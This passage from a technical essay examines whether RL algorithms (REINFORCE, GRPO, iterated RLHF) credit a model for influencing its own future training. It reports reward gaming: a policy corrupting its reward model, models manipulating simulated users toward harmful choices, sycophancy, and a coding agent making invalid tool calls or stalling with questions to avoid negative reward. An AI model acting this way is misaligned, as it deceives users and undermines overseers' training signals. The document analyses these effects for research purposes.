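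Once *x* passes about 0.37, Sim is worth more than Real, so REINFORCE should learn to choose Sim and exploit there, for an average of 0.6 points. The best policy with a shared parameter chooses Real and always completes the task, for an average of 1.8 points. The policy that evolution strategies found is impossible with a shared parameter because it behaves differently in Sim and Real.

Logging the simulated action and crediting it with the episode's reward as well restores the missing part of the derivative. The two actions then contribute 1 − *x* and −(5 + *x*), which add up to the full derivative. The same change would work if Sim and Real had separate parameters. Sharing parameters is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the policy incentive.

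### Habits that continue past the end of an episode

Sharing can still produce behaviour that looks like an investment in later episodes. In the earlier charging example, a day's deliveries earn 1 if the robot charged its battery the evening before and −1 otherwise. Suppose charging also reduces the reward by half a point and an episode lasts three days.

Charging on either of the first two evenings gains 1.5 points within the episode. Charging on the third evening loses 0.5 points, because the benefit comes in the next episode. A policy with a separate parameter for each evening would learn to skip the last charge. With one parameter for all three evenings, training favours charging every time, because the total gain is 1.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 points.

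The third charge then helps an updated version of the robot the next day. The robot earned no reward for this help and lost half a point for the charge, but the gains from the other two evenings outweighed the loss. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to help later episodes is still hidden, and the robot helps them incidentally.

This kind of spillover requires a version of the behaviour that increases reward within an episode. Practice that increases reward only by changing the weights has no such version, because the weights stay fixed until the episode ends.

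### Tabular guarantees that no longer hold

Tabular Q-learning chose Real in the original environment, but its convergence proof no longer guarantees this if Sim and Real look the same. Both choices then lead to what the algorithm treats as one state, so it assigns them the same value, which leaves no lasting incentive to choose Real. It still learns to exploit in that state, because the supervisor blocks both actions equally often. REINFORCE can distinguish the two choices because it credits each with the rewards that actually followed.

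Q-learning may also compute its targets from a combination of choices that the network can't produce. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls the resulting error *delusional bias*. In its example, an agent that takes action 2 in four states in a row earns a reward of 2 at the end. But one weight controls the value of action 2 in all four states, with opposite signs in the second and third, so a policy that picks action 2 in one of those two states can't pick it in the other.

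The best policy the agent can represent takes action 1 at the start. This earns 0.3 and has a one-in-ten chance of leading to the last state, where action 2 earns 2, for an average of 0.5. Q-learning settles on a policy worth 0.3. It computes its target for the second state as if the agent will take action 2 in the third, but raising the value of action 2 in the second state lowers its value in the third. Lu and colleagues showed that Q-learning finds the better policy if it skips the conflicting updates. They argue that a larger network doesn't remove the problem, since any network of limited capacity has some combinations of choices it can't represent.

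Sarsa doesn't assume the best next action, but it has other problems. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) explains that alternating between estimating values and acting greedily on them can fail under function approximation, even with full Monte Carlo returns. So bootstrapping doesn't cause all the failures.

Policy gradients avoid the greedy step, but they can also get stuck at a bad policy when states share parameters. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, analyse an agent that moves between a left and a right state. Switching states costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 and staying on the right is free. The agent must choose "right" with the same probability in both states. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left, always choosing "right" costs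 1.2 on average, compared with 5.4 for always choosing "left". Yet if the probability of "right" starts below about 0.32, gradient descent on the cost lowers that probability to zero.

When the agent almost always chooses "left", it loses 2 by moving right once, and then usually loses another 2 by going back. It must choose "right" several times in a row to benefit. The chance of choosing "right" twice is proportional to the square of the small probability of choosing it once, so its derivative is zero when that probability is zero. With separate parameters, the agent could first learn to stay on the right once there, and then learn to move there.

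In this example the update is the true gradient, unlike in Simulation-Oversight, and it accounts for all the reward. Training gets stuck at a local optimum, which could also happen if the return covered many updates. Adding the cross-update term therefore wouldn't guarantee that training finds a policy that shapes its updates well.

DeWeese and Qu's remedy is to draw a fixed rule, such as "always right", and follow it for *k* steps before drawing another. They proved that the result approaches the best fixed rule exponentially fast as *k* grows. They don't discuss supervisors, but the idea would also change the shared version of Simulation-Oversight. If one draw determined both the simulated action and the real one, "always exploit" would earn −3 in Real and "always complete" would earn 2, so training would favour completing the task. The credit given to a rule would include its effect on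 the supervisor's check, so the simulated action wouldn't need to be logged.

#### Discounted updates without an objective

On the within-episode view, training maximises reward per episode. But with a discount below 1, the usual policy-gradient update may not maximise any objective. The true gradient of the discounted return multiplies the update for step *t* by γ<sup>t</sup>, which implementations generally leave out. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found that this factor was missing from all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library, including PPO.

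They proved that the update without this factor need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent can earn a reward of 1 only by choosing action 1 in two successive states. The two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, set the probabilities of doing so, and the average updates are

$$F_1 = \gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2) \qquad\qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$$

where σ′ is the derivative of σ. If both came from one smooth function, the rate at which *F*₁ changes with θ₂ would equal the rate at which *F*₂ changes with θ₁. The first is γ times the second, so no such function exists unless γ is 1.

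That example has separate parameters for the two states, so parameter sharing isn't the cause. But sharing can make the consequences much worse. In another of their examples, one parameter controls every choice and the discount factor γ is 0. Action 1 earns 1 in the first state. In the second state it loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100. Action 2 has the same rewards with the signs reversed. The update counts only immediate rewards, and the second state's are twice as large, so training moves towards always choosing action 2. That policy earns −99 in total, compared with 99 for always choosing action 1. It is also the worst possible policy under the discounted objective, which counts only the first reward when γ = 0.

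Nota and Thomas explain that the update does not account for how changing the policy changes the states it visits. This is another influence that training leaves out, but this one acts within a single episode. Their theorem covers exact on-policy updates, and they caution against applying it directly to replay or to PPO's clipped objective. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. The bias disappears at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models.

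### Policy churn

Networks also change their behaviour in ways that no reward prompted. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often DQN-style agents playing Atari games changed their preferred action. After one update on 32 transitions, the preferred action changed in about 9% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

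The changes continued at about 5% per update late in training, when performance had levelled off. Langlois and Everitt's proof requires the learner's rule for choosing actions to converge, so deep networks depart from its assumptions in this way too.

To find the cause of the churn, Schaul and colleagues trained a copy of an agent on data from a fixed policy, and in another test replaced bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns. Neither change reduced the churn much, but switching to a linear approximator reduced it sharply, which suggests that deep networks are largely responsible.

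Churn also affects the data an agent collects. Agents that always took their preferred action, with no added randomness, still learned well in many games because that action kept changing. When the researchers also reduced churn by letting a rarely updated copy of the network choose the actions, performance often collapsed.

An action can therefore change the policy's behaviour in states far from the one where the agent took it. Those changes can help later learning, but the algorithm gives the action no credit for them. Churn probably also makes it harder to learn to steer an update, because the effect of one action on later behaviour is mixed with many incidental changes.

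These measurements count changes in the top-ranked action, which can flip when two values are nearly equal. A policy gradient adjusts probabilities more gradually, so the 9% figure shouldn't be applied to REINFORCE or PPO. However, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports that both policy and value networks change their outputs for states outside the training batch.

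### Learning in memory and learning in weights

A policy can also adapt without changing its weights. RL² does this with a *recurrent* network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. A language model can adapt by reading a record of its earlier attempts, which is called *in-context learning*. Ordinary policy gradients reward an early attempt for improving a later one if the return includes the rewards from both.

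Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model this way. It got up to three attempts at each task. After a failure it wrote a reflection on what went wrong, then started again from the same position with its record of earlier attempts. The return for an action in attempt *n* was

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

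where *g* is the return within one attempt and γ<sub>traj</sub> is a discount between attempts, usually 0.6. If a first attempt fails but makes the second succeed for a reward of 1, its actions get a credit of 0.6. The reflections also get credit for the reward that follows.

The table gives percentage success rates for this method and for the best ordinary reinforcement-learning baseline. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop is a simulated shopping site.

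| Task | Ordinary, one attempt | Ordinary, three attempts | Cross-attempt return, one attempt | Cross-attempt return, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, the model did worse than the baseline on its first attempt and much better by its third. We would expect this if training rewarded the model for giving up some early success in exchange for information. A discount factor of 0.6 worked best on two of the three tasks, but the model did better on Minesweeper at 0.9.

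As in RL², the weights stayed fixed during each set of attempts. The code then updated them on a batch with eight sets per task. A first attempt could earn credit for the third attempt in its own set, but not for how it changed the weights or for anything the updated model did later.

Other recent methods give early attempts even less credit for their own results. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) includes an option to set the reward for exploratory attempts to zero, as Stadie and colleagues did with recurrent networks. *MAGE* (2026), which trains language models to play against a range of opponents, uses the reward from the final episode of a series.

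Exploration that helps later attempts doesn't prove that training gave credit for that help. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model to choose among three slot machines, with a record of earlier choices in its input. When they set the discount between episodes to 0, so that choices got no credit for rewards in later episodes, the model still explored and its performance hardly changed. Its choices varied when the record contained little information and became more consistent as evidence accumulated. They compare this to Thompson sampling, a strategy that picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best.

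Rentschler and Roberts trained the model only on data collected in advance from random actions, so it could not have influenced its own updates. It still learned to explore. The discount mattered more on a grid world where each episode took several steps. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.408 with no credit between episodes and 0.670 with a discount of 0.9.

Memory could also provide the practice within an episode that the charging example needed. A model that learns to try unfamiliar options to improve its next attempt might keep doing so on its last one. Those choices would then enter the training data and change the next update, although training did not reward the model for that effect. The risk is smaller if the model can detect that no attempts remain, because training can then teach it to stop exploring at that point.

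SEAL rewards a model for writing useful fine-tuning data, so it gives credit for a change in weights. Zweiger and colleagues point out that the reward for a piece of data depends on the model's current parameters, so a complete state would have to include them, even though the model can't read them. Because a reward measured on an older version may no longer apply, they computed every reward with the current model.

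*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) replaced training with direct edits to the weights. A 27-billion-parameter model examined its own weights and its answers to mathematics problems, then wrote programs that changed those weights. It produced eight candidate edits in each of five rounds. The experiment's code kept the edit that most improved accuracy on 500 hidden problems, or kept none if accuracy didn't improve. The resulting model wrote the next set of edits. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

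No gradient rewarded the model for writing a good edit. The model could read the results of earlier edits and learn from them in context. The choice among eight candidates acted as an outer loop that selected for accuracy in mathematics, so it would favour a better editor only if the same change to the weights happened to improve both mathematics and editing.

Memory and weights can also change together. Suppose a model keeps its notes through a weight update, and its return includes rewards from attempts before and after the update. An ordinary policy gradient would then credit the first attempt with all the later reward, whether the notes or the new weights produced it. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the later attempts with the notes erased, and again with the old weights restored.

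## Retrained reward models in RLHF

Like notes and weights, a retrained reward model in RLHF can carry a model's influence past an update.

In the basic form of RLHF, developers fit the reward model only once, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the responses' scores. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it, so no response can change how a later one is scored. The policy trains with REINFORCE or PPO on one-response episodes, and a response gets no credit for anything that happens after the update.

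A fixed reward model becomes less reliable during training because the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the preference data. The reward model makes more errors on these responses, and the policy learns to exploit the errors. In *iterative RLHF*, developers try to fix this by collecting new preferences on the current policy's responses, retraining the reward model and continuing training. A response can then change the scores of later responses, which raises the question of whether training rewards it for doing so.

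### The full gradient when the reward model adapts

Gauthier and colleagues write iterative RLHF as a two-level problem. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. For each policy, retraining finds the φ that minimises the reward model's loss *L* on that policy's responses. The policy's full objective is its average score under the retrained model, minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

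$$F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi L(\theta, \phi)$$

Changing θ affects *F* both by changing the responses and by changing the reward model that scores them. The gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{standard policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J}_{\text{parameter-steering term}}$$

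To calculate the second part, they use the fact that the loss has a slope of zero at its minimum. The slope must stay at zero as the policy changes, which determines how φ* has to move:

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L$$

where *H* is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to φ.

They then rewrite the term using an *influence function*, a tool from statistics that measures how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a response *y* to a prompt *x* with loss ℓ, the influence is *I*(*x*, *y*) = −*H*⁻¹∇<sub>φ</sub>ℓ(*x*, *y*). With this substitution, the steering term becomes an ordinary policy gradient with an unusual reward. The whole of ∇*F* is what REINFORCE would compute if each response earned

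$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\, I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

where ḡ is the average gradient of the policy's scores with respect to φ. A response earns extra if training the reward model on it would raise the policy's average score. REINFORCE and PPO use only the first part, because they treat the reward model as fixed at each update.

The steering term resembles the cross-update term, with the reward model's update in place of the policy's own. But *F* measures the score a policy would get from a reward model that had fully adapted to it, not the sum of rewards over successive rounds.

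### What the steering term would reward

A reward model with one weight is enough to work out the term by hand. Suppose polite responses score φ and rude ones score −φ, and retraining fits φ to annotators' numerical ratings by least squares. (Gauthier and colleagues also start with numerical ratings, then extend the derivation to pairwise comparisons.)

Half the policy's responses are helpful and polite, with a rating of 3, and half are useless and polite, with a rating of −1. The best fit is φ = 1, which gives both kinds of response a score of 1, so REINFORCE does not favour the helpful ones. The steering term is +2 for a helpful response, whose rating raises φ, and −2 for a useless one, whose rating lowers it. Adding this term to the score gives effective rewards of 3 and −1, the same as the annotators' ratings. Gauthier and colleagues call an optimal policy "naturally self-correcting"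 in this sense.

The same reward model can give the opposite result. Suppose the policy nearly always writes polite responses with a rating of 1, so φ is again 1. A rare rude response scores −1, but annotators rate it −5. Retraining raises φ to fit that rating, which also raises the score of every polite response. The steering term for the rude response is +4, so its effective reward is 3, compared with 1 for a polite response. Without a drift penalty, the policy that maximises *F* is rude one time in eight. Its average score rises from 1 to 1.125, while its average rating falls from 1 to 0.25.

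So the full gradient can reward a policy for corrupting its reward model. It would also reward a response that fools the annotators. The term measures the reward model's errors against their ratings, so if they overrate a response, the term credits it for training the reward model to do the same.

*Foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), the remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, adds a version of the steering term to the policy's objective. The exact term requires inverting *H*, which is impractical for a large reward model. They replace *H* with the identity matrix, use the current φ instead of the fully retrained one, and replace the average gradient ḡ with the gradient of the response's own score. For numerical ratings *U*, this leaves

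$$\tilde R(x,y) = -\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\, \lVert \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) \rVert^2$$

The squared length can't be negative, so only the reward model's error determines the sign. Overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it.

| Response | Rating | Score | Exact steering term | FPO's simplified term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and polite | 3 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Useless and polite | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
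| Rare rude response | −5 | −1 | +4 | −4 |

The simplified term discourages the rude response because it includes only the effect that training on a response would have on that response's own score. It omits the effect on the scores of all other responses, which was the source of the reward for corruption. FPO in this form is therefore better described as correcting the reward model's errors than as restoring the missing incentive.

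The correction needs the true rating *U*, which developers don't have for new responses. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from the reward model's last two checkpoints. If a response's score fell between them, the method treats the score as too high and subtracts reward.

### Does the missing term cause collapse?

Gauthier and colleagues describe a loop they call *alignment collapse*, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors. They attribute it to the missing steering term. Without that term, the policy gets no reward for steering the reward model, but its responses still determine what the reward model learns.

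One of their proofs shows how this can go wrong in an idealised case, where the reward model is linear and the policy finds its exact best response in every round. That response always points in the direction of the reward model's initial weights. Retraining on it can change the weights' length but not their direction, so the reward model never learns that better responses lie in another direction. The policy therefore preserves the reward model's initial mistake without being rewarded for doing so.

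In a larger simulation, a policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where the true value peaked at one target. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, it trained on five new samples and a buffer of the latest 50. Under standard training, the policy first moved towards the target and then drifted away. Under FPO, it reached the target, and the result held over five random seeds.

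That comparison favours FPO for a reason unrelated to steering, because the FPO objective included the true value of each point, while the standard policy was trained only on the reward model's scores. A control given the true values in some other form would have separated the effect of steering from the effect of this extra information.

The ablations also suggest that omitting the steering term from the policy gradient is not enough to cause collapse. All these runs omitted it, yet standard training largely avoided collapse with hidden layers of 256 units and came close to the target when the buffer kept every past sample. Enlarging the buffer from 1 sample to 500 didn't consistently help.

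Experiments with PPO on language models have given similar results. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter model over four rounds of preference collection, reward-model training and PPO. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators, and the reward models that trained the policy had 70 or 160 million parameters. The gap between the small models' scores and the large model's scores shrank with each round, though the gains levelled off after about three. Policies that had drifted far from their starting point ended the first round with negative scores from the large model, but by the fourth round equally distant policies kept positive scores.

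Wolf and colleagues got the best results by pooling the preference data from all rounds and restarting the policy from the same base model each time. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy failed to recover from early exploitation, and its average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Restarting also limits self-influence, because the next policy inherits none of the parameters that produced the previous round's responses. Those responses still shape the next reward model, but a habit of steering updates could not build up in the weights.

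### The Llama experiment and the convexity assumption

Gauthier and colleagues tested FPO on the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using selection instead of REINFORCE or PPO. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight responses of at most 32 tokens, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. FPO added its correction to the scores before this selection. A frozen copy of the same Llama model supplied the preferences, based on the probability it assigned to each response. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

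| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences vs standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO vs standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| FPO with true preferences vs lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The version in the first row has the same problem as the simulation, because it used the frozen model when choosing responses and the baseline could not. Some of its advantage may come from favouring text that the original Llama would also have written. The lookahead version is the fairer test, since it used no extra information when choosing responses. Its lead is small but statistically significant (*p* = 0.029, one-sided). However, each method had only one training run, and the significance test reflects variation between questions, not between runs. The experiment took about ten hours on a laptop, so it is weak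 evidence about training at scale.

The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is *strongly convex*, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Without this assumption, retraining could produce any of several reward models instead of a unique one. Gauthier and colleagues checked the assumption at 81 points in the ten-dimensional simulation, and it failed at every one.

They also compared the policy gradients from the exact and simplified formulas at those points, and the directions agreed closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. That supports the simplification, but it doesn't show that either formula predicts the effect of retraining, because the exact formula depends on the assumption that failed. Retraining the reward model with and without certain responses and comparing the scores would test this directly.

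The assumption is more plausible in the Llama experiment, which trained only the reward model's final layer, because fitting one linear layer to pairwise preferences is a convex problem. But the two-level problem requires the reward model to adapt fully to the policy, and this one never did because it took only a small step after every four prompts.

### Users who change

People who rate a chatbot can also change in response to it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the system change how a person evaluates its actions. In the paper's example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first, so the first exposure earns a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each further exposure earns 100.

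If every response is its own episode, a policy gradient credits the first exposure only with its immediate reward of −100. If the return covers five steps, exposing Bob every time earns a total of 300, and the first exposure also gets credit for the later rewards. Training then creates a state incentive to change Bob, even though no update takes place during the conversation. Carroll and colleagues show that always exposing him maximizes the summed reward if there are more than two steps.

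Freezing a reward model fitted to Bob's original preferences would remove the gain from changing him. But if developers fitted the reward model after he had become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy would keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". Shortening the return is also only a partial solution, since they found that it can create other incentives to influence people.

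In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested summed feedback with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an iterated version of KTO, which makes responses from highly rated conversations more likely and those from poorly rated ones less likely. KTO is not a policy gradient, but it also gave each message credit for the ratings of the whole conversation.

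In one environment, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as gambling. Those who did had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks and push users towards the harmful choice. The change in the user came before the last rating, so the credited return included its effect.

In the same paper's best-known result, which used single-message therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it, even when they were only 2% of the population, and it behaved appropriately with most others. Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming* rather than *tampering*, because the model exploits a weakness the user already has instead of changing the user in a deeper and more lasting way. Training could credit the model for a lasting change only if the return included the same person's later conversations,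 and the returns in this paper ended with the current one.

### Training on live product feedback

Several companies have described training on feedback from real users, and in these cases the reward mostly covers a short stretch of interaction.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used heart reactions to messages from Meta's chatbot to fit a reward model on a million examples. They kept the reward model fixed while training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the best of four sampled responses, which is again selection, not a policy gradient. In a live test, the most strongly optimised version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. "Bye" also appeared in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and follow-up questions fell by about half.

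Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, which explains the goodbyes. The reward model scored one response at a time, so it did not penalize a premature goodbye for the messages that never followed. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back in their second week, but the model earned no reward when users came back. They suggest using retention as a signal in future work, which would make the credited reward also depend on slower changes in users.

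OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward for an April 2025 update of GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. OpenAI had earlier said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. On that account, the reward did not capture the slower effects on users. OpenAI did not specify which reinforcement-learning algorithm it used.

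*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), published by the coding company Cursor, describes a clear case of policy-gradient training on live user feedback. The model suggests edits as programmers type and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with acceptance probability *p* earns *p* − 0.25 on average, so the model should make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Deploying a new version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

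Good suggestions may make programmers more willing to accept later ones. This simplified reward gives an early suggestion no credit for that growing trust, although later versions of the model benefit from it. The production reward is more complicated and accounts for possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code, so it may capture some of a suggestion's immediate effects.

Cursor later trained its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) reports that Cursor deployed a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

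| System | What earned the reward | Changes in users inside the return | Changes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated advice | ratings summed over a conversation | acting on advice before the last rating | anything after the conversation |
| Meta's chatbot | predicted heart for one response | none after that response | leaving early, returning later |
| GPT-4o update | several signals, including thumbs up or down | immediate reactions | longer-term changes in use |
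| Cursor Tab | accepting or rejecting a suggestion | the immediate decision | growing trust or annoyance |
| Composer | responses to the agent's work, usually within an hour | early reactions to an edit | slower changes in working habits |

Composer also learned a behavior that looks like avoiding its own update. The training code originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

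Ordinary credit within an episode is enough to explain this. Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard task always earns −1, and the policy makes a broken call with probability *p*. Without a baseline, each attempt makes further attempts less likely, while the broken calls are discarded and contribute nothing to the update. The average REINFORCE update is then *p*(1 − *p*) in favour of broken calls, the same as if a broken call earned 0. A baseline of −1 would remove this push. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

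In a second case, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell until the team changed the reward. Here too, the model gained within the current interaction, so training could reinforce the behaviour without crediting it for rewards that later versions earned.

Longer tasks could delay rewards until after the next update. Composer currently gets most feedback within an hour, well before the next version is ready. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before a user evaluates the result. Suppose the reward for an edit depended on whether the code was still there the next day, and a newer version of Composer had maintained it in the meantime. An ordinary policy gradient would credit the original edit with an outcome that the newer version helped produce.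 If the newer version had been trained on that edit, some of the credit would be for shaping the update, although one edit would have very little effect on an update that uses billions of tokens.

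## Outcome-reward training of language models

When a task has a checkable answer, developers can train a model without a reward model. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs code the model wrote against tests, and gives the whole response a single score. This program stays the same throughout training, so responses cannot change it. But developers often add prompt filters, stored notes or several cooperating copies of the model, and these can carry the effects of one response into later training.

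### One GRPO update

GRPO draws a prompt. The current model writes a group of responses to it, and the checking program scores each one. The code then subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability by the difference.

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average, 0.25, gives the correct response +0.75 and the others −0.25 each. Training makes the tokens of the correct response more likely and those of the others less likely.

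Suppose one of the wrong responses tried an unfamiliar method, and training on it helps the model solve the next ten problems. That response's number is still −0.25, because the code calculated all four numbers from the four scores before changing any weights. GRPO omits the cross-update term, as REINFORCE does with Monte Carlo returns.

The group average includes the response's own score, and a baseline that depends on the action can bias an update. Here, including that score only makes the update smaller. Lambert shows that a method called RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others, gives the same numbers multiplied by a constant. In the group of four, the constant is 4/3 and the numbers become 1 and −1/3.

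GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which turns 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.5 and −0.5. If two responses in the group are correct, each gets only 0.87, so correct responses get more weight when they are rare.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the average effect when every answer is either right or wrong. If *p* is the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, plain REINFORCE increases *p* itself, while GRPO with large groups increases

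$$2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$$

Both functions rise with *p*, so on a single prompt, always answering correctly is the best policy under either. They differ in how they weigh prompts against one another. The slope of GRPO's function is 2 at *p* = 0.5 and about 4.6 at *p* = 0.05, so the same small increase in *p* counts about 2.3 times as much on the harder prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change which response training favours if outcomes are random. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO made models extremely overconfident in predicting the probability of chance events, and that removing the division fixed this. A small example suggests why. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, one response predicts 70%, another predicts 90%, and each is penalised by its squared error. The 70% prediction has the lower average penalty, 0.21 against 0.25. But in a group of two,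 dividing by the standard deviation turns any gap between the rewards into +0.71 and −0.71. Training therefore favours the 90% prediction, because it gets the higher reward whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

Other variants adjust the size of each token's update. Dr. GRPO drops the division. GSPO uses one importance ratio for a whole response, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. CISPO caps the ratios but keeps every token's gradient. None of these variants adds reward earned after the update.

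Standard GRPO lets a response affect the size of its own update because it averages over the tokens in each response. Each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer is penalised a tenth as much as each token of a wrong 100-token answer, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. The averaging explains this behaviour without any credit for later reward, although an observer might conclude that the model had learned to protect itself from updates.

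### Interference within an episode

A response can include many steps, such as running commands and reading the results. The final score reflects anything that interfered with the response, including a length limit that cuts off the answer.

Suppose a model can solve a task with a shell command or a slower built-in tool. If it tries the command, it succeeds 80% of the time when the command runs and 20% of the time when security software blocks it. The software blocks the command half the time, so the overall success rate is 50%. If the built-in tool succeeds 60% of the time, GRPO favours using the tool, and this is a state incentive.

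If the code discards every episode with a blocked command, the command appears to succeed 80% of the time and GRPO favours it instead. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) recommends forming batches without regard to outcomes, because filtering responses by reward or postponing long ones makes the batch depend on those outcomes.

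This set-up creates no policy incentive. If the software decided what to block by testing the model on other prompts, GRPO would not credit the model's behaviour on those prompts for the access it gained here.

### Choosing prompts by success rate

If all responses in a group get the same score, every difference from the average is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Many systems therefore discard such groups and sample more until the batch is full, as *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports one run on mathematics with tools in which this filter removed 60.7% of groups.

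The chance of a mixed group depends on the model's success rate:

$$U(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

where *G* is the group size. For groups of eight, *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives a chance of 99.2% if the model succeeds half the time and 33.7% if it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time. The model's abilities thus determine which prompts change its weights.

A model could avoid training on a prompt by failing all eight attempts, but GRPO doesn't reward it for this. A failed response gets a negative advantage if any other response in the group succeeded and zero if none did. Davis and Recht's derivation covers any filter that depends only on how many responses in a group were correct. Such a filter changes the prompt's weight at each success rate, but the average update on that prompt never pushes the model towards wrong answers. A model that always fails a prompt could still keep failing it, because its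 groups would never produce an update.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) defines filtering as a mask applied after sampling, which leaves the current distribution of responses unchanged. Other filters choose prompts before the model answers them, so earlier answers can affect which prompts it receives later. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a filter that selects prompts by past success rates, then checks them again. Most of the prompts rejected at the second check were relatively easy, so the recorded success rates were not a reliable guide.

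Better filtering doesn't always improve the model. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a filter based on a critic's predictions raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points, but accuracy improved significantly in only four of twelve settings. In all four, the critic predicted that the model would fail most of the candidate prompts.

These filters let a response influence later training, but GRPO still scores that response only against its own group. The model therefore gains nothing by failing on purpose, just as with replayed problems.

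### Responses that span a weight update

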